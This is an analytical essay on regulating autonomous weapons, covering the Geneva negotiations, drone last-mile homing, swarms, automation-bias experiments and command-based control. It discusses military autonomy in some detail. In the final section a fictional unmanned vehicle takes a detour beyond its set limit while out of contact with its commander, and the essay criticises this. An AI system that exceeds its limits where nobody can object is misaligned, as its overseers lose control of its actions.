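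On 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise that gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the Swiss government and the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay. On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the Red Cross law blog, argued again for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

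The new mandate requires the experts to draft an instrument, which goes further than a mandate for more discussion. But states postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished. The experts are due to report in 2028.

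## Does human control need to follow the function? The argument and the cases that test it

The Geneva texts concentrate human control on choosing and attacking targets. The reasoning behind that approach has four premises:

1. People can separate a weapon's functions, and so make rules for its targeting that leave its navigation alone.
2. The grave legal and moral judgements, such as whether a person is a lawful target, arise in mission tasks.
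3. Human control belongs where those judgements arise.
4. A person placed there really controls the outcome.

The conclusion is that armed forces may automate operational tasks freely, but not mission tasks.

This conclusion goes a little further than the premises support. Control might belong at the choice of target and elsewhere too, and then nobody could automate operational tasks "freely". "Mission tasks" is also too broad, because it includes driving a supply truck, which few people would object to automating. A defender of the argument can answer the second objection by limiting the conclusion to tasks that lead up to or apply force, but the first is harder to answer.

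### One program for two jobs

The same camera and computer can serve both navigation and targeting, as they reportedly did in the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Banning such computers would also take away navigation that works under jamming, while allowing them for navigation would leave most of the targeting equipment in place.

Boulanin called autonomy a "diffuse" technology that is hard to track or measure because it depends mainly on software. An inspector could photograph a drone's camera and chip without learning whether the drone held a target list, and an army could load one the night before an attack.

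The defender can reply that two functions may share a computer and still be separate. *Autonomous Weapon Systems for the Land Domain*, Milani's submission to an Australian military concept paper, describes current machines as chains of programs that each do one thing well, such as detecting objects or estimating position. Engineers can break such a chain, for example by deleting the target profiles. If the drone still finds its way but no longer reacts to vehicles, its functions are separate enough for a rule to treat them differently. This reply seems right for a government that wants to control its own weapons, but it helps much less with checking someone else's.

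If one image program supports both navigation and targeting, the same scene may also cause errors in both. Boulanin described a study in which software labelled a picture of a lion as a library after researchers made changes too small for people to see. In another, software identified objects with over 99 per cent confidence in images that meant nothing to people. Both studies are more than ten years old, but they show that an image program can fail on a scene that looks ordinary to its operator.

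This matters when one function is supposed to guard against errors in the other. Take a drone that may attack only inside a fixed area. To attack a harmless object outside that area, the drone has to misjudge its position and mistake the object for a target. If each error occurs on 2 per cent of flights and the two are independent, they coincide on one flight in 2,500. If fog causes both, they could coincide on one flight in 50. Designers who rely on the area limit should therefore give the drone a way to estimate its position without the camera.

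### The drone that loses its link

In Ukraine, a single drone manoeuvre can involve both steering and attacking. An operator marks a truck on the video, jamming cuts the link, and the drone flies on into the truck. Wood and colleagues call this "last mile" autonomy and describe it as a fail-safe for missions in which people would otherwise keep control. One Ukrainian manufacturer, TAF Drones, advertises a module that it says allows precise targeting after communication fails, even if the target moves. Another, The Fourth Law, advertises a similar product.

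Steering into a target is part of the attack, so it is a mission task under the purpose test, and a strict reading of the argument would forbid the drone from doing it autonomously. That would be odd, because a person has already looked at this truck and decided to destroy it. In 2025 onboard guidance typically took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers in 4 to 40 seconds. When only four seconds remain, there is little left for a person to judge.

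The defender can therefore say that a person made the judgement before the link failed and that the machine only carries it out. Lundgren and Wood similarly consider it much less fraught for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than to find a target for a person to track.

But the truck may drive behind a barn, and two similar trucks may come out on the other side. The software must then decide which one the operator marked, which is identification again, and if it guesses, it has in effect selected a target. As in the earlier case, the drone was sent to hit a target chosen by a human, but now it may hit a different one. A strict rule would make the drone break off whenever it loses sight of the target for more than a moment and has no link. That would waste many drones in the conditions that armies bought the module for.

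The medium-range strike drones that Ukraine's special operations forces were using in 2026 can continue by terrain matching after they lose contact. At the same 25 metres per second, a drone that loses its link 30 kilometres from the target flies on for 20 minutes, and nobody can call it back. Almost all of that flight is navigation, an operational task. Yet the operator's information about the target is 20 minutes old when the drone arrives, compared with a few seconds old for the drone that homed in on the truck. A rule that restricted homing but not navigation would therefore restrict the safer of these two flights.

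Some fallback modes also let the weapon choose its target. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, that can reportedly "capture fixed targets in case of emergency" without an operator. Its software was trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and doubt that this is enough for a weapon likely to kill a vehicle's occupants. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary far more than successive frames of a film. But continuing towards a marked target is different from finding one after losing contact with the operator. The American directive of 2012 prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from finding their own targets in this way, which still seems a sensible limit.

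### Endurance and range

Boulanin warns that advances in operational functions could make a weapon more effective in attack. The defender can reply that making a weapon more powerful does not by itself create a new judgement. A better engine also makes a tank more dangerous, but nobody thinks a person should therefore control the fuel injection.

Endurance is a better test, because the longer a weapon searches, the longer the attacker's judgement has to hold. Federico Borsari of the Washington think tank CEPA argues that even the Harpy, which can search for nine hours, is predictable because it cannot learn or change the rules that people set for it. That is a fair description of the munition, but the attacker's judgement about harm to civilians depends on the radar's surroundings, which can change during the search.

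Range has a similar effect. If a munition can fly 20 kilometres from its launch point in any direction, it can reach about 1,260 square kilometres. If better power management doubles that distance, the area grows to about 5,030 square kilometres, and the area a commander may need to know about grows with it. CEPA points out that autonomous weapons need a lot of computing and battery power, so designers have to trade endurance and range against speed, payload and cost. Improvements in an operational task can therefore relax a physical limit that previously made a written one unnecessary.

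A defender of the argument can reply that the judgement still arises when the commander decides to launch. Range and endurance are facts the commander has to weigh, as artillery officers have always weighed the range of a shell. This reply is convincing about where the judgement arises, but it also means that somebody must control endurance as part of that judgement. The munition's software may manage the battery by itself, but it should not use the energy it saves to extend the search. If a tailwind would let the munition stay for another forty minutes, it should still stop searching at the time its commander set.

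### Swarms and the supply of human attention

A swarm can change the effect of an attack without any of its members choosing a new target. Suppose a commander approves a strike by one small drone on a radar beside a row of houses. The drone misses, and the swarm itself assigns six more to the same radar. The commander judged proportionality for a single warhead, but seven explosions may endanger the people in the houses far more. Lundgren and Wood note that developers may design swarms to succeed by saturation instead of precision, and recommend that definitions name this ability.

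The defender can classify this kind of coordination as part of the attack, as Hayir did with swarms that divide up targets, and require a limit on the number of drones per target. This deals with the seven explosions but not with the effect of swarming on the people in charge.

Milani expects that a person supervising five ground robots will be able to do little else. He imagines a section of eight soldiers in which about half control roughly 20 armed robots between them, while the others handle supplies, communications and command. If each of an operator's five robots reported one possible target a minute, the operator would have 12 seconds for each target. If better navigation and obstacle avoidance then let the army give the same operator ten robots, that time would fall to six seconds, even though the army had not automated any part of targeting.

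Automating operational tasks can thus use up the attention that people need to control targeting. A defender who wants people to make the grave judgements has to care about this ratio, but a rule that let armies automate operational tasks freely would not regulate it.

Wood and colleagues add that an armed drone may behave differently after it loses contact with its leader or the rest of the swarm, and that how a swarm selects its actions may be so unlike human reasoning that people can neither supervise it at the time nor work out afterwards what happened. Little is certain about either problem because the technology is so new.

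### The Patriot and the Tornado

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its two crew. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) partly blame two Patriot accidents that year, which killed three people in total, on failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer. In their account, an error in an automated decision aid set off a cascade of human and machine failures, which was more likely to happen because units habitually left the automated settings on.

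The case supports the argument up to a point, because the failures occurred in tracking and identification. These are mission tasks, where someone who accepted the premises would look for failures.

But the query works only if the aircraft's transponder replies, and a transponder might lose power without any warning light in the cockpit. The crew would fly on, believing that friendly forces could identify them, while the battery received no reply. An undetected fault, which is a matter of health management, could then lead to a missile launch. Horowitz and Kahn discuss the Patriot's systems and leave open whether the Tornado's transponder was working.

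The defender would reply that a failed transponder makes no grave judgement and only gives bad information to the people who do. That is true, and it is consistent with the second premise. It also means that sound judgement on the ground depends on fault detection in a friendly aircraft, which is a strong reason to set strict standards for at least some operational tasks. The habit of leaving automated settings on raises a different problem, because the officers who established it influenced the launch before anyone in the battery had seen the Tornado.

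### Is the last decision the right place for a person?

Some writers reject the idea that human control belongs where the grave judgement arises. CEPA quotes the philosopher Jovana Davidovic, who argues that any moral difference depends on "what works better" for safety and for avoiding harm to civilians, not on how far the operator is from the final decision. If software has the same information and rules as an operator and hits the wrong target less often, requiring a person to decide would cause more deaths. Milani reports a similar argument by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do because they have no survival instinct, and so none of the fear or desire for revenge that leads soldiers to commit crimes.

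Davidovic seems right that distance doesn't matter morally in itself. But the comparison requires error rates for a given weapon in a given place against an enemy who is trying to deceive it, and armies rarely have those before they attack. The law also places its duties on people. Someone has to be able to explain why a particular attack was justified, and a good average record doesn't provide that explanation. A defender of human control can reasonably demand that anyone who wants to remove the person produce the error rates first.

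Another objection is that the important human decision often comes much earlier. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) draw on a *Washington Post* report of December 2024 about Israel's Lavender software. They think the early accounts of operators deciding within seconds were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. This conflicts with the account of the officer who described a 20-second check, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. If Kahn and her co-authors are right, the commander who set that level had more influence over who died than the analyst who approved each name.

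The defender can widen the third premise to cover this, since setting a threshold for targets is a mission task. Several people who may never meet then share control, and a rule that requires one person to give final approval covers only the last of them.

### How well people check a machine's advice

The fourth premise is about people, so experiments can test it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable.

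In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify pictured aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer.

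They did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. People with a moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. With other factors held constant, they switched after its advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. People who got every practice round wrong switched over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every practice round right.

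The advice was often correct, so a switch is not necessarily a mistake. The later study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring harmful trust. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Apart from the practice scores, the table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

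| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which people followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds that the study counts as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures people are most likely to quote, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, understate the problem because they seem to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice was right, so there was no wrong suggestion to follow. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 such rounds, and the study has 516. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are the better guide because they cover only wrong advice.

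For the same reason, the 45 per cent figure probably doesn't mean that people reject good advice nearly half the time. The study counted everyone who did not switch, which would include people who were already right when the AI agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own answers.

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Cadets also paid more attention to how the adviser was described. They switched answers nearly twice as often when it was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, while young civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason,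 though they can't prove it. The cadets were all volunteers from one country who earned a little course credit, and they took the test three years after the public did. ChatGPT was released in between.

Conditions in a targeting cell may also be worse than in the experiment. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst who opens a list of recommended targets sees the software's answer first. The experiment also could not measure failures to act when the software gives no alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when the software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So as targeting software improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder to catch.

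Armies are reducing the number of people who could catch errors. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, software that helps to find targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed over two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information within minutes that once took hours or days. Some of the saved work was surely clerical. Still, if twenty people handle as many targets as two thousand did, each person has far less time to question each target.

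The defender would do best to treat the fourth premise as a condition that armies have to meet. Armies could train operators as West Point may have done, ask them to classify a target before they see the software's answer, and limit how many targets one person handles. They could also include known wrong targets in exercises, much as deminers hide dummy mines, and count how many the operators approve. Armies need some measurement like this to know whether the person in the loop is controlling anything.

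### Naming each function

If "operational" and "mission" are too coarse, users can instead list what the machine does, as Lundgren and Wood proposed in November 2026. Users start from a basic definition, a machine-based weapon that can identify, select and engage targets by itself, and add terms for the purpose at hand. They can specify which steps of the kill chain the machine performs by itself, its level of autonomy, whether it targets people or objects, whether it is designed to be lethal, and whether it works in a swarm.

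| Weapon | What it does by itself | Terms worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack on a marked truck | Track, engage | Against objects; only after the link fails |
| Harpy | Find, fix, track, target, engage | Against objects; up to nine hours |
| Swarm that shares out marked targets | Track, engage, divide the targets | Swarm; limit on drones per target |

This is clearer than any single label because a delegate can see from the top row that a person chose the truck, and from the next row that nobody chose the particular radar. The scheme also shows whether a weapon targets people or objects. Lundgren and Wood think regulation is less urgent if it targets only objects.

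However, Lundgren and Wood's list omits several of the terms in the table, including the time limit and the limit on drones per target, although they say others may extend it. Their template also allows only one level of autonomy for all the functions it names, which repeats the problem of rating a whole vehicle on a smaller scale. Giving each function its own level would solve this.

A definition also doesn't determine what control to require. Lundgren and Wood deliberately take no position on which weapons are acceptable, so two governments could describe the Harpy in identical words and still disagree about whether to ban it. They think the expert group's September 2026 definition is too broad. A weapon designed only to destroy objects is still "capable" of causing deaths if debris falls on a town, so the definition could cover it. They accept broad definitions for basic principles, but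 a treaty with detailed duties would need a longer definition. Negotiators would then have to agree on every added term, which would be hard after three years of argument over whether to include the word "identify".

### Matching the weapon to its weaknesses

Milani starts from what happens when a robot fails, and would limit its weapons according to its weaknesses in targeting, navigation and behaviour. In the near term, he favours robots weighing 20 to 100 kilograms with small-calibre guns. A robot that is poor at identifying targets might carry no weapon, carry only a non-lethal one, or work only where there are no civilians.

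This approach has an advantage over the functional argument because it counts bad navigation as a reason for a smaller weapon. A robot that recognises tanks perfectly but often gets lost would not qualify for a large warhead.

A weapon's risk depends on how often it errs and how much harm each error does. A robot with a small gun might wrongly kill one person in every hundred missions, while a missile might go wrong only once in a thousand missions but kill twenty people when it does. The expected number of wrongful deaths per mission is 0.01 for the robot and 0.02 for the missile, so the missile is twice as dangerous even though it errs a tenth as often. But if an army sends out twenty robots for every missile, the robots cause ten times as many wrongful deaths. Anyone who classifies weapons by risk therefore has to decide whether to measure it per weapon or per operation.

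The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows these numbers beforehand, and an army that wanted a large warhead would have a strong incentive to test in good conditions. A list of functions is cruder than a risk estimate but much harder to manipulate. That is a good reason to keep the list as the trigger for a review and use risk to decide how strict the review should be.

### Control through command

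Another alternative drops the requirement that a person supervise a task as it happens. *Meaningful Human Command* argues that an enemy can cut any link that constant control depends on, and that waiting for a person loses the speed that armies want from autonomy. It proposes treating the machine more like a subordinate. A commander states the mission's purpose, the limits and the risks worth taking, and the machine works out how to do it. The commander and the unit remain accountable.

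In a fictional example, a soldier is badly wounded, no helicopter can come, and the commander sends an unmanned vehicle to take the casualty to a field hospital. The vehicle's software offers a fast route over open ground, a slower one partly under trees, and a steep, well-hidden one. The commander picks the route under the trees and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to the enemy rises above a set limit, and send a recommendation if a necessary detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey.

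At first the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends the commander a message, but it is delayed because the vehicle is in a dead zone. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message arrives.

The vehicle carries no weapon, but driving it involves a grave judgement, because choosing the route means weighing a wounded soldier's chances against the danger to the rest of the unit. The defender had limited the argument to tasks that lead up to force in order to exclude harmless driving, such as the supply truck's, but that limit excludes this case too. Without it, driving counts as the vehicle's mission task, and the argument would forbid the army to automate it. Neither result looks right. The delegation seems acceptable because a person chose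 between the risks and left the machine to deal with trees and dust.

*Meaningful Human Command* accepts that the mutual trust between a commander and soldiers doesn't apply to machines, so commanders would have to base their confidence in machines on tests. It also describes how easily people could forget this. If a supply vehicle kept following the platoon sergeant because of a software quirk, the soldiers might conclude that it had grown fond of the sergeant.

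The detour is a weak point in the example. The paper presents it as good initiative, but the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could object. That may be the right choice for an ambulance, since stopping could kill the patient. An armed drone built on the same principle might widen its search or accept a less certain match because it could not reach its commander. The commander's order specified when the vehicle should ask, but not what it should do if no answer came. Orders to an armed drone would need to cover that case in advance. For anything that affects whom or what the drone attacks, the safe instruction is to stay within its limits and abandon the attack if it can't.
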